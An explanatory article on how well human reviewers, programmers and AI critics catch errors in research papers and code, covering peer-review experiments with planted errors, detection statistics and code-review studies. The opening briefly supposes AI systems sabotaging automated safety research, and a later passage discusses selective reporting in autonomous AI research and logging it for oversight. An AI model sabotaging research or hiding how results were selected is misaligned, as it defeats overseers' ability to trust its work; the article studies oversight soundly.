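# How well people catch subtle errors in research

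## What counts as catching an error, and how it is measured

Researchers check one another's work when they referee a manuscript for a journal, rerun an analysis or repeat an experiment, and readers sometimes find faults years after publication. Error detection is the part of this checking that looks for mistakes rather than judges whether the work is new or important. Studies have measured how well people do this in medicine, psychology, software engineering and mathematics, and recently in papers that AI systems wrote.

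AI systems already do some research on AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they worked on ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools. If AI systems start producing safety research faster than people can read it, how many of its mistakes will people find? *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that such research will contain systematic errors that nobody notices, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it.

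### Kinds of error

*Development of a checklist to detect errors in meta-analyses in systematic reviews* uses a definition from Brown and colleagues, who count a step or conclusion as an error only if it is "demonstrably and unequivocally incorrect", judged by logic or by what the data can support. This excludes differences of taste, such as preferring one of two defensible statistical models. The checklist's developers look for mistakes that a trained analyst should or could have known to avoid, but they concede that deciding which mistakes qualify is partly subjective.

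The simplest errors are arithmetic ones, such as a wrong sum, a misprinted figure, or percentages that add up to more than 100. A coding error makes the analysis program do something the researchers didn't intend, such as dropping some of the patients. Data-handling errors are similar. The retraction notices collected in *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis* include wrongly entered data for six subjects and a misidentified cell line.

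A study with a design error could not have answered its question however carefully it was run. One example from machine learning is data leakage, where test questions end up in the training data and the system's score overstates its ability. In an inference error, the conclusion does not follow from the results, though the results themselves may be correct. This happens when a proof has an invalid step or an author treats a correlation as a cause.

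Omissions can be hard to catch because every sentence on the page may be true. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, created omissions by deleting text from psychology papers, including the sentence explaining how one study's main measure was calculated. Overstated conclusions are errors of wording. Researchers call wording "spin" when it makes results look stronger or more favourable than the data support.

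None of these labels shows how serious an error is. An error is major if it undermines a main conclusion and minor if it doesn't. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* describes a test statistic printed as 1.70 instead of 1.07. Nothing else depended on the number, so the error did little harm. The same mistake in a relative risk, which compares how often a disease occurs in two groups, could end up in a later policy analysis.

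### Who checks, and what they can see

Which errors a checker can find depends first on what the checker has to look at.

| Checker | Normally sees | An error out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Referee | The manuscript and its supplement | A bug in the analysis program |
| Statistical referee (asked specifically to check the design and the statistics) | The manuscript, sometimes the study plan | Patients recorded in the wrong group |
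| Code reviewer | A program, or a proposed change to one | Data that were wrong before the program read them |
| Data editor | The manuscript, the data and the code | Experiments the authors ran and left out |
| Replicator | The published methods, plus new data | The step at which the original study went wrong |
| Proof assistant (a program, such as Lean, that checks formal proofs) | A theorem and proof in a formal language | A formal theorem that differs from the one the author meant |
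| AI reviewer (a language model that writes a review or a list of errors) | Usually the manuscript; with tools, also cited papers or code | Anything its operator did not supply |
| Auditor of the whole record | Text, data, code and logs | Decisions that nobody logged |

Most refereeing falls in the top row. Referees seldom have the data or the analysis code, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out, and would have little time to use them. Some journals have therefore appointed data editors. Pick, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *The SORTEE guidelines for data and code quality control*, knew of seven such journals in ecology and evolutionary biology, and describe the job as helping authors meet archiving standards rather than gatekeeping. In economics, *Guidance on testing replicability of code*, written by the American Economic Association's Data Editor for its journals, allows the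 editor to pass the check to someone else who has the necessary software, data or computing power.

A data editor can attempt a reproduction, which means rerunning the original analysis on the original data to see whether it gives the reported numbers. A replication instead repeats the study with new data to see whether the finding holds. A successful reproduction does not rule out errors in the code, because a program with a bug will produce the same wrong number every time, so someone still has to read the code to check for bugs.

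Checking a paper's data and code may not reveal how its results were selected. Suppose a researcher runs forty versions of an experiment and writes up the one that scored best on the test data. The code for that version still runs and reproduces the reported numbers. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, call this post-hoc selection bias, and they want journals to require logs of the entire process for research that AI systems carry out autonomously. A full record of such research is feasible because software can log each step as it happens, whereas human scientists rarely leave a comparable record.

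### Two rates

The detection rate is the share of actual errors that a checker reports. Papers on AI reviewers usually call it recall. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the checker flags as flawed.

Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate is much use alone. A referee can get a detection rate of 100% by objecting to every sentence, or a false alarm rate of zero by objecting to nothing. Less extreme readers also differ in how sure they need to be before they object, and a reader who lowers that threshold will tend to catch more errors and raise more false alarms. So a higher detection rate shows better checking only if the false alarm rate has not risen too.

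The balance between detections and false alarms matters most when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, a checker with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5% would flag 14 wrong claims and 49 sound ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, would be only 22%. If just two of the 1,000 claims were wrong, precision would fall below 3%, and someone would have to work through about fifty false flags to find one or two real mistakes.

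The false alarm rate also depends on whether the experimenter treats each claim or each paper as an item, so rates per claim and per paper are not comparable. If each sound claim has an independent 5% chance of being falsely flagged, a flawless paper with 100 claims will almost certainly get at least one false flag.

Researchers then have to decide whether a given comment caught the error. "The statistics need more detail" might or might not count as spotting a wrong test, and a looser rule gives a higher detection rate from the same reviews. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, required an AI reviewer to name the right place in the paper and describe the same error as the one on file. A second language model compared the descriptions. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, had three language models from different companies judge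 each case and took the majority verdict. They sent doubtful cases to a further judge that had the full paper.

### Planted and natural errors

Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many errors there were. The direct way to know this is to plant them. The experimenter puts mistakes into a manuscript, proof or program and counts how many the checkers report.

Zubeldia and colleagues made four copies of each paper and left one clean. They gave each of the other three one general error, one error in the mathematics, one in the numbers and one in what the paper said about a cited work. The errors came in three grades, from subtle (a flipped sign on a minor term) to blatant (an equation whose units cannot match). Spreading the errors over three copies kept any one copy from having implausibly many. They used the clean copy to measure false alarms, but a paper without planted errors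 may still contain errors of its own, so they had to check each complaint about a clean copy before calling it false. Litvak did not attempt that step and says that the benchmark does not measure false positives.

The weakness of planted errors is that the experimenter chooses how hard they are to find. Litvak threw out a first set as too basic. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to write errors that would invalidate a paper's claims, then filtered out those that were easy to find. The filters removed 61% of one model's errors and 93% of another's. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorted its errors by type, from small formula edits to faulty reasoning and flawed experimental design. A detection rate therefore depends as much on the errors chosen as on the people or machines looking for them. Nobody knows the mix of errors in ordinary papers, so researchers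 can't reweight the results to match it.

Natural errors, which authors made in their own work, are realistic by definition, but it is hard to confirm that they are there. Son and colleagues started with withdrawn preprints and complaints on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. They kept only recent cases in which the authors had admitted the mistake and a reader could see it in the paper. More than 27,000 candidate complaints were narrowed to 91 errors in 83 papers. They judged severity by whether the authors published a correction or retracted the paper.

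Each of those filters is sensible, but together they select for errors that somebody had already caught and that the authors could not deny. They exclude coding bugs that show only in the code and errors that everyone has missed. *Improving open and rigorous science* notes that uncorrected errors are prevalent in the literature. The incomplete list also distorts the other rate. Son and colleagues treated their list as complete, so they would have counted a real but unlisted error found by a model as a false positive, though they thought such cases highly unlikely.

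### Pooling several checkers

Journals rarely rely on one referee. If each of *n* independent checkers finds an error with probability *p*, all of them miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and so at least one finds it with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If three checkers (*n* = 3) work independently and each has a 30% chance of catching an error (*p* = 0.3), the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, the same as for a single checker who catches 66% of errors. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) used a model of this general kind to plan how many people should test a piece of software.

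The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half the errors have *p* = 0.55 and the other half have *p* = 0.05. The average is still 0.3, so a single checker still finds 30% of the errors. But three checkers find 91% of the easy half and 14% of the hard half, or 53% overall. Ten checkers find 70%, compared with 97% under the formula. Finding 90% would take 32 checkers instead of seven.

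This happens when misses are correlated, meaning that different checkers miss the same errors for the same reason. In the example, once one checker has missed an error, the chance that the next will miss it too rises from 70% to 79%, because the error is now more likely to be a hard one. After three checkers, nine in ten of the remaining errors come from the hard half, and a fourth checker of the same sort will mostly repeat the others' work.

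Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, proved that whenever errors differ in difficulty, a calculation that uses the average *p* underestimates how many remain after two or more readings. In one example, where a reader catches 90% of misprints on average, the true expected number left after four readings is 22 times the estimate. Tierney gives the standard deviation of *p* in that example as 0.05, but the parameters in the note's table imply about 0.10. At 0.05, the ratio would be nearer 3. Tierney adds that the warning also applies to debugging programs, perhaps more strongly.

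Checkers can also complement each other. Suppose one referee finds 60% of the statistical errors and no chemical ones, while another finds 60% of the chemical errors and no statistical ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the pair finds 60% of all errors, whereas the formula for independent checkers would predict 51%. Choosing people with different blind spots can therefore catch more errors than adding people. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the opposite case in AI research agents, which may make the same mistakes because they share weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data.

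The same arithmetic applies to natural errors, where the total is unknown. In the 1970s the mathematician George Pólya suggested a way to estimate the total from the work of two proofreaders. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* errors appear on both lists, the text contains about *ab*/*c* errors. For example, if they find 20 and 15 errors, with 10 in common, the estimate is 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proved that for independent readers the estimate is nearly always close once a text has enough errors.

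The estimate can be badly wrong if the readers do not find errors independently. Suppose two readers look for 100 errors of the mixed kind described above. Each finds about 30, and about 15 of those are the same, so the estimated total is 59. Together they have found about 45, so they would conclude that about 14 remain, when 55 do. Agreement between reviewers is reassuring only if they would not all have missed the same errors.

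### Kinds of evidence

Experiments with planted errors measure detection rates directly, in both manuscripts and programs, but only for the errors the experimenter chose. In studies of spin, some readers get an overstated summary and others a plain one, and the difference in their judgements measures the effect of the wording. Randomised trials of checklists and statistical referees can show whether an extra step improves papers, but not how many errors it catches. Replication projects retest findings that had already passed review, so they give some idea of what reviewers miss, though a finding can also fail to replicate by chance. Programs that recompute published statistics can cover thousands of papers, but they detect only one narrow kind of inconsistency. In mathematics, researchers can translate a theorem and its proof into a language that a proof assistant checks. This process, called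 formalization, comes closest to providing a complete list of naturally occurring errors. Schemes that pay people for each error they find show what motivated readers can still find after the ordinary checks. Comparisons between AI and human reviewers use several of these designs and share their weaknesses, especially the doubt about whether planted errors resemble real ones.

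## Experiments that plant errors in manuscripts

Medical editors were planting errors in manuscripts by about 1990, and the best-known figures on what referees miss still come from medical journals. Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, helped run one of the early experiments, in which reviewers in Scandinavia got the same flawed paper either in English or in their own language. Riis told Science News, in *Journal bias*, that those who read the English version had a higher opinion of the paper and missed more of its errors. Perhaps the details were harder to follow in a second language, or reviewers expected a paper in English to be better.

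### How many errors reviewers find

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, sent a modified paper with eight weaknesses to about 420 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal in Britain. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. The study tested whether hiding the authors' names from reviewers or requiring reviewers to sign their reports would help them find more weaknesses, and neither made any difference. One group didn't know it was in a study and did no better or worse than the others, so awareness of being studied probably doesn't explain the low average.

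In the same year Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues published *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* They had written a manuscript about a made-up trial of propranolol for acute migraine, put 10 major errors and 13 minor ones in it, and sent it to all 262 reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The 200 or so who replied missed two thirds of the major errors and more than three quarters of the minor ones. 68% of the reviewers failed to notice that the trial's results did not support its conclusions.

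The largest of these experiments involved 607 BMJ reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomised trials. They chose trials about ways of organising clinical work, on topics such as medical records, so that no reviewer would be far outside their own field. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%, which is close to Baxt's 34%.

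The slight rise in the average across the three papers doesn't show that reviewers improved with practice, because the papers differed and the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had done worse on it. They found an average of 2.11 of its major errors, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

Reviewers in the Schroter trial knew the papers were part of a study, and some searched the literature and found the original articles. A few concluded that the paper must be sound because it had been published, while others realised someone had tampered with it and looked harder for errors. Schroter and colleagues could not say whether these effects raised or lowered the average number of errors found, though they doubted the change was large.

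### Which errors they catch

BMJ reviewers caught biased randomisation more often than any other error in all three papers. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get which treatment, so that the groups are alike at the start. If the people running the trial can influence who gets which treatment, the healthier patients may end up in one group, making the comparison unreliable. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting the paper pointed out this flaw, compared with fewer than 40% of the rest.

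Schroter and colleagues say that editors should not expect reviewers to notice errors to do with the context of the study.

The difference is likely due to where reviewers can find the evidence. A trial report describes its randomisation in a sentence or two of the methods section. Courses on reading trials teach people to look there, and the reader only has to compare the description with a known rule. To see that authors have misjudged how their study fits with earlier work, a reviewer has to know that work or look it up, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

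Inconsistencies between numbers are hard to catch for another reason. Each number may look plausible by itself, so the reader has to compare two of them, often from different tables, and do some arithmetic. In Baxt's study, 32% of reviewers spotted the unsupported conclusion, almost the same as the average for that paper's major errors, even though spotting it required them to keep the results in mind while reading the discussion. This error mattered more than the others to anyone who planned to use the drug.

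### Training reviewers

The BMJ trial tested whether training would help reviewers. After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues invited one group to a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. They posted a second group a self-teaching package based on the same materials, and gave a control group no training. The reviewers received the second paper two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

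| Group | Major errors found in the second paper (of 9) | In the third paper (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers caught about one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did, but even the better of the two trained groups missed almost two thirds of the errors. On the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons, and they concluded that the benefit had gone. However, the averages fit a small lasting benefit about as well as none. The gap narrowed from 1.0 to 0.7 errors for the package and from 0.8 to 0.5 for the workshop because the untrained reviewers partly caught up, not because the trained ones got worse.

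Training had a longer-lasting effect on how severely reviewers judged the papers. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the controls. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%. Papers this bad deserved rejection, but the reviewers weren't given a sound paper, so the trial can't show whether training made them better at telling bad papers from good ones or just more likely to reject any paper.

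Wong, Strowd and colleagues (2017), in *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents*, tried a longer programme on people with less experience. They recruited 78 neurology residents (doctors training in neurology) at nine American hospitals and universities. Over about a year, each resident was to review five manuscripts with ten planted errors in each, and half of the residents had a mentor to discuss each review with. Wong and colleagues scored the reviews for general quality on a five-point scale and did not use the number of errors found as an outcome. On the last manuscript, the mentored residents averaged 3.25 and the others 3.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

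The mentored residents did not do significantly better on a test of statistics and study design either. Both groups scored lower at the end than at the start, though the final test used new questions, which may have been harder. Busy schedules also interfered with the study. Sixty-four residents reviewed the first manuscript but only 44 reviewed the last, and mentors and residents often missed their meetings. The mentored group still felt that they understood research methods better. Most of the BMJ reviewers had also expected to improve, including 81% of those asked after the workshop. People's own assessments are evidently a poor measure of whether training has made them better at finding errors.

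According to a Cochrane review of ten studies, training reviewers may slightly improve their detection of errors. The BMJ trial does not support a much stronger conclusion.

### The same errors in a more welcome paper

Reviewers who miss a flaw only because they lack the knowledge to recognise it should miss it equally often whatever else the paper contains. Emerson, Leopold and colleagues tested something close to this in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010). They invented a trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint replacement or spine surgery, in which all patients had a dose before the operation and half continued taking antibiotics for another day. They wrote two versions of the manuscript, one in which one treatment worked better and one in which there was no clear difference. Both versions had identical methods sections and the same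 five subtle errors in the same places.

The team sent one of the two versions to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reports. The reviewers had agreed months earlier that they might receive a test manuscript, but no one told them when it arrived. On average, they found 0.41 of the five errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the null version. They also rated the methods section lower in the null version (7.53 compared with 8.24), although it was identical in both.

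So some of the reviewers who missed an error in the positive paper would have caught it if the result had been different. A plausible explanation is that a null result makes readers wonder what went wrong and recheck the methods, while a clear benefit does not. Seth Leopold, who presented the work, worried about the consequences for medicine. If journals prefer positive trials and reviewers also check them less, new treatments will look more effective than they are.

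Reviewers were also more likely to recommend publishing the positive version (97%) than the null one (80%). Science News reported that support fell from 98% for the positive version to 71% for the null one at one journal, and from 97% to 90% at the other, where the difference was not statistically significant.

Okike and colleagues (2016) sent 119 reviewers for one of the same two journals an invented study of communication and safety during surgery, again with five subtle errors. 62 reviewers saw the names of well-known surgeons at prestigious institutions on the manuscript, and the other 57 saw no names. Of those who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). But both groups found the same number of errors, on average fewer than one of the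 five. In the 1998 BMJ experiment, hiding the names also left the number of errors found unchanged, but it made reviewers *less* likely to reject the paper. Reviewers' recommendations can evidently change a good deal, in either direction, without any change in how many errors they find.

### Stopping at a fatal flaw

One of the reviewers in a BMJ experiment later objected to the approach. Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal, had written in Times Higher Education that he once put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. (The number of errors matches the experiment by Godlee and colleagues, but the number of reviewers does not.) Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, replied that she had been one of those reviewers and had not known that the paper was a test. She had told the editors that the paper had fatal flaws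 and would probably never be publishable, listed three of them, and offered a fuller list, which the editors never requested. Greenhalgh thought that many reviewers would do the same, since there is little point in listing every fault in a paper that already has fatal flaws.

Schroter and colleagues acknowledged that some reviewers in their trial may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject the paper. If so, counting the errors in a report underestimates how many the reviewer noticed, or could have noticed with a little more time.

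It helps to set the errors that reviewers found beside what they recommended.

| Experiment | Share of planted errors found | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues (major errors) | 34% | 59% reject, 34% revise, 8% accept |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper (major errors) | 29% | 58% to 70% reject |
| Emerson and colleagues, positive result | 8% | 97% publish |
| Emerson and colleagues, null result | 17% | 80% publish |
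| Okike and colleagues, names shown | under 20% | 87% accept |
| Okike and colleagues, names hidden | under 20% | 68% accept |

(In the row for the BMJ trial, the lower figure is for reviewers who later dropped out and the higher one for those who stayed.)

Greenhalgh's objection applies only to people who rejected the paper. In the two orthopaedic experiments, most reviewers wanted the paper published, so they can't have stopped because they had found a fatal flaw. In *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016), Okike told Retraction Watch that the team had made the errors subtle on purpose, to avoid spoiling the general impression of the paper, and that reviewers may have had larger matters in mind. That is a fair reason not to treat these very low detection rates as rates for serious errors, but they are still a concern for anyone who relies on reviewers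 to find subtle ones.

The objection that reviewers stopped listing errors once they had decided to reject has more force where the errors were major, because many reviewers did reject those papers. But in the study by Baxt and colleagues, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who would have accepted the paper found 17%. The BMJ reviewers showed the same pattern, with those who did not reject reporting fewer errors. Stopping early is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for short lists, since the reviewers who rejected the paper had the longest ones.

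This does not prove that they listed everything they saw. A reviewer who named four errors might have been able to name seven. If all 117 had noticed all ten major errors but left most of them out of their reviews, the overall detection rate in Baxt's experiment would rise from 34% to 70%. That is an upper limit, and the true rate must be well below it.

This does not change the result for the other 82 reviewers, who made up 41% of those who gave a recommendation. They found 27% of the major errors on average, and they thought the paper was acceptable or repairable.

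The BMJ reviewers' scores on the first paper varied more than chance would produce, which is some further sign that they differed in how long they kept going. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of reporting each error, independently, the standard deviation of the scores would have been about 1.4. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of academic publishing, reports that it was 1.9. Differences in skill or effort could also explain the extra variation.

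Greenhalgh also complained that the BMJ treated reviewing as a technical job of spotting errors rather than a matter of judgement. On that view, reviewers should be scored on their recommendations. By this measure they look much better, since about two thirds of the BMJ reviewers rightly rejected the paper, although they reported fewer than a third of its major errors.

But a rejection is weak evidence that the reviewer saw what was wrong. None of these experiments included a sound version of the same paper, so nobody knows how many reviewers would have rejected it too. Up to four in ten of the BMJ reviewers who rejected a paper didn't mention its biased randomisation, which was its most visible flaw. And the experiments with author names and positive results show that recommendations also depend on things other than errors.

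How much a missed error matters also depends on how the review is used. An editor who is only deciding whether to publish a paper may need just one correctly identified fatal flaw. Authors who want to fix their work and editors who have asked for revisions need the whole list, because any error that no one mentions is likely to remain in the published version. A rejected paper may go to another journal with three of its nine errors corrected and the other six still in it.

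### When finding errors is the only task

Readers who don't have to judge a paper have no reason to stop looking once they find a fatal flaw. In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015) asked 260 readers in seven countries to examine the tables and figures of one published article and report any discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that could not both be true. The errors were already in the article rather than planted. The article described a stem cell treatment for heart failure. It had been through peer review, criticism after publication and a second statistical review, and the journal still stood by it.

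Cole and colleagues knew of 37 discrepancies before they began, and the readers found two more. In one table, 18.1% of 200 patients were listed as having a certain kind of lesion, which is impossible because each patient is 0.5% of the group. In another, a measure of oxygen use went from 1546 to 1539, but the change was printed as −29.3 instead of −7. Some patients had died or dropped out according to one account but came back for check-ups according to another.

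The readers missed 95.3% of the errors, and 62% of the readers found none. The scoring was lenient because a reader who pointed out several discrepancies of one type in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type in the table.

Half of the readers were medical students, so the figure is a poor guide to what referees would do. Readers spent about 20 minutes, whereas reviewers in the BMJ training trial spent just under two hours on a paper, going by the averages in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. More experience and time helped only a little. Readers who had published research and spent at least the median time still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

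Readers found 1.8 discrepancies on average, which is close to the two or three errors that referees report. But the typical reader found none and one found 26, which is evidence against the idea that people get bored after finding a handful, however many there are.

How readers used their time may be a better explanation. When Cole and colleagues asked them afterwards, only 30% described searching both main tables for discrepancies. Despite the instructions, many had been comparing the two groups of patients or working out what the results meant. They most often found a discrepancy that such reading would turn up, a difference between the groups in how well their hearts pumped before treatment, but 82% still missed it. The figures also implied that a patient scored −24.8 on a scale of heart failure symptoms that has no negative values. Seeing this takes a calculation, and nobody noticed it.

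The discrepancies also differed greatly in how hard they were to detect. If each reader had had a 4.7% chance of detecting any given discrepancy, the chance that all 260 would miss a particular one would have been about four in a million. Yet all 260 missed the impossible patient, so adding more readers of the same kind would have been a slow way to find it.

People whose job is to look for discrepancies do far better, though they still miss many. In *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*, three scientists each read the same 100 trial reports, typically spending 23 minutes on a report. They and a senior colleague agreed on a list of 479 discrepancies. Of these, 62% were found by only one of the three scientists and 14% by all three, so having a second and a third reader helped a lot. On average, each scientist found 46% of the listed discrepancies.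 The true rate was lower, because the list leaves out any that all four people missed.

### Experiments since 2020

The best evidence on how well human reviewers catch major errors comes from experiments done around 1998 and in the early 2000s. Nearly all the reviewers were reading about clinical trials, and Schroter and colleagues warned that their results might not apply to other kinds of study. Reviewers today have better software and more reporting guidelines, but no figures of the same quality show whether they catch more errors.

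Recent experiments that give human reviewers flawed papers are scarce, and they may not measure how often reviewers catch the flaws. In *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024) showed some participants a paper with a deliberate flaw, then corrected it after they had submitted their first review, to test whether they would stick to their original scores. The flaw was meant to produce a low first score, so the experiment gives no detection rate. In a survey of randomised experiments in working peer review systems, revised in January 2026, Boudreau describes the whole subject as having had only "limited causal investigation". The 2025 and 2026 benchmarks that plant hundreds of errors, such as *FLAWS*, test AI reviewers.

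## Experiments on finding bugs in code

Programmers read one another's code, although referees rarely see a paper's code. Since the 1970s, software engineers have run experiments on how many bugs programmers find this way. Code suits such experiments because the experimenter can often prove that a bug is real by running the program.

### Inspection and code review

In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a formal procedure for inspecting code. A moderator first checks that the code is ready and picks a small team. The author explains what the code is for, and each inspector then reads the code alone and notes possible defects. Next the team meets, and one member explains the code aloud piece by piece while another records the defects. The author corrects the defects only after the meeting, and the moderator checks the corrections before the code moves on.

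Most organisations now review code with a lighter process than inspections. A programmer submits a change, and a tool shows colleagues the old and new lines side by side. One or two of them read it when they have time and leave comments, the programmer revises the change or defends it, and someone approves it. As Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) point out in *Less is More*, this avoids the inefficiency of inspections but also drops the structure that kept them reliable, so findings about inspections may not apply to this kind of review.

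### Reading the code or testing it

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, asked whether people find more bugs by reading a program or by running it. Their participants were 42 students and 32 professionals from NASA and the Computer Sciences Corporation. The four programs were short and contained 34 faults in total, most of which the original programmers had made.

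Each participant used three methods, each on a different program. For code reading, they worked out what each piece of the program did, combined the pieces into a description of the whole, and compared that with the specification. For functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing its code. For structural testing, they read the code and wrote inputs to execute every line, then compared the output with the specification.

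On average, participants found half of the faults in a program. The professionals found 5.09 faults per program by reading, 4.47 by functional testing and 3.25 by structural testing. Reading worked best for them even though they mostly used functional testing at work and the code had no comments. The students did no better by reading than by functional testing.

The methods also found different kinds of faults. Readers found nearly half of the interface faults, in which one part of a program makes a wrong assumption about another, while people using either kind of testing found less than a third. Functional testing was best at exposing faults that made the program take the wrong path. Structural testing did poorly on omissions, and 44% of the people using it found none of them, presumably because tests designed to execute every existing line don't reveal which lines are missing.

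The professionals thought they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%. Their estimates tracked the true share fairly well after they read the code (a correlation of 0.79), but were unrelated to it after functional testing. So when programmers have only tested a program from the outside, their confidence may be a very poor guide to how many of its faults they have found.

In the experiment, the professionals found about 75% of the faults in a 147-line set of list-handling routines but only 28% in a 365-line database program. The longer program may have been harder because of its length, but it also had different faults, and the experiment included too few programs to separate the two explanations.

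People who spent longer on a program did not find more of its faults, and those who found the most per hour tended to find the most overall. Participants set their own pace, and skilled programmers are probably both quicker and more thorough, so hurrying doesn't necessarily help. The professionals missed half of the faults even at an unhurried pace, averaging 2.75 hours per program, or roughly 80 lines an hour.

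### Looking for security flaws

In a 2013 experiment, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of them found all seven, and more experienced developers were not reliably better at finding them. The developers who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, as would be expected if some reviewers report flaws more readily than others.

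In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tried to find out whether developers miss flaws because they lack the knowledge to recognise them or because they don't look carefully enough. Without mentioning security, they asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program for managing employees' holidays.

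For 80 of the reviewers, the change inserted a user's text directly into a database command, which let users run their own commands. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. For the other 66, the program accepted any whole number as a quantity, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Both flaws come from failing to check user input, and reviewers could detect either from the code they were shown.

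After the first review, Braz and colleagues told everyone that the code contained a security flaw, without saying what kind, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Planted flaw | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked quantity | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 (68%) |

Nearly half of those who had missed the SQL injection found it once they were warned to look, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it. The warning helped much less with the unchecked quantity, where reviewers had to work out the attack themselves rather than recognise it. Most research errors are probably more like the unchecked quantity, because a new analysis can go wrong in ways that no textbook describes.

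The warning seems to have helped by redirecting people's attention, not just by making them read the code again. The change also contained an ordinary bug, which 76 reviewers found on the first reading and nobody found on the second.

In *Less is More*, Braz and colleagues randomly assigned 150 participants to review code with no special instructions, or to look for security problems with or without a checklist. The code had two flaws: an error message that gave away sensitive information and an outdated method of encryption. The paper reports that asking participants to look for security problems made them eight times as likely to detect a flaw. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve on that, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code.

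The eightfold increase may be smaller than it sounds. In the 2021 experiment, "seven times more likely" referred to a ratio of odds, while the shares were 65% and 21%, a ratio of about three. If the eightfold increase is also a ratio of odds, it would raise a 20% chance of detection to 67%, which is still a large increase from one sentence of instructions. Someone who wants a colleague to check for a particular error, such as test data leaking into training, should say so.

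### What reviewers comment on

Developers who review code at work seem to need a reminder to consider security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) surveyed about 180 developers, 105 of whom worked on software where security matters. When asked what they look for in a review, nine mentioned security. When later asked about security specifically, 111 said they always consider it.

Review comments on real projects fit the first answer better than the second. Braz and colleagues cite a study by di Biase and colleagues, which found that only about 1% of review comments in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, concerned possible security flaws. Most changes may have had no such flaw, so this isn't a detection rate. But Chromium's reviewers did tend to miss certain kinds of flaw, including buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

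Reviewers as a group know about a wide range of problems. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) went through 135,560 comments on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and the programming language PHP. Reviewers had raised concerns about 35 of 40 types of coding weakness. Whether the one or two people reading a given change will think of the right type is another matter. Many open-source projects that require a review of every change still find large numbers of security flaws after release, as Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) note in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*

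### A model that criticises code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people and a language model found problems in code written by ChatGPT. The model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to point out such problems. The people were contractors from the pool that OpenAI paid to help train ChatGPT, and they had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and they typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, though most examples were short.

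Some of the bugs were subtle ones that contractors added to ChatGPT's code. The contractors checked that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The other bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which a contractor had already noticed during ordinary work. These were less severe on average and easier for people to find.

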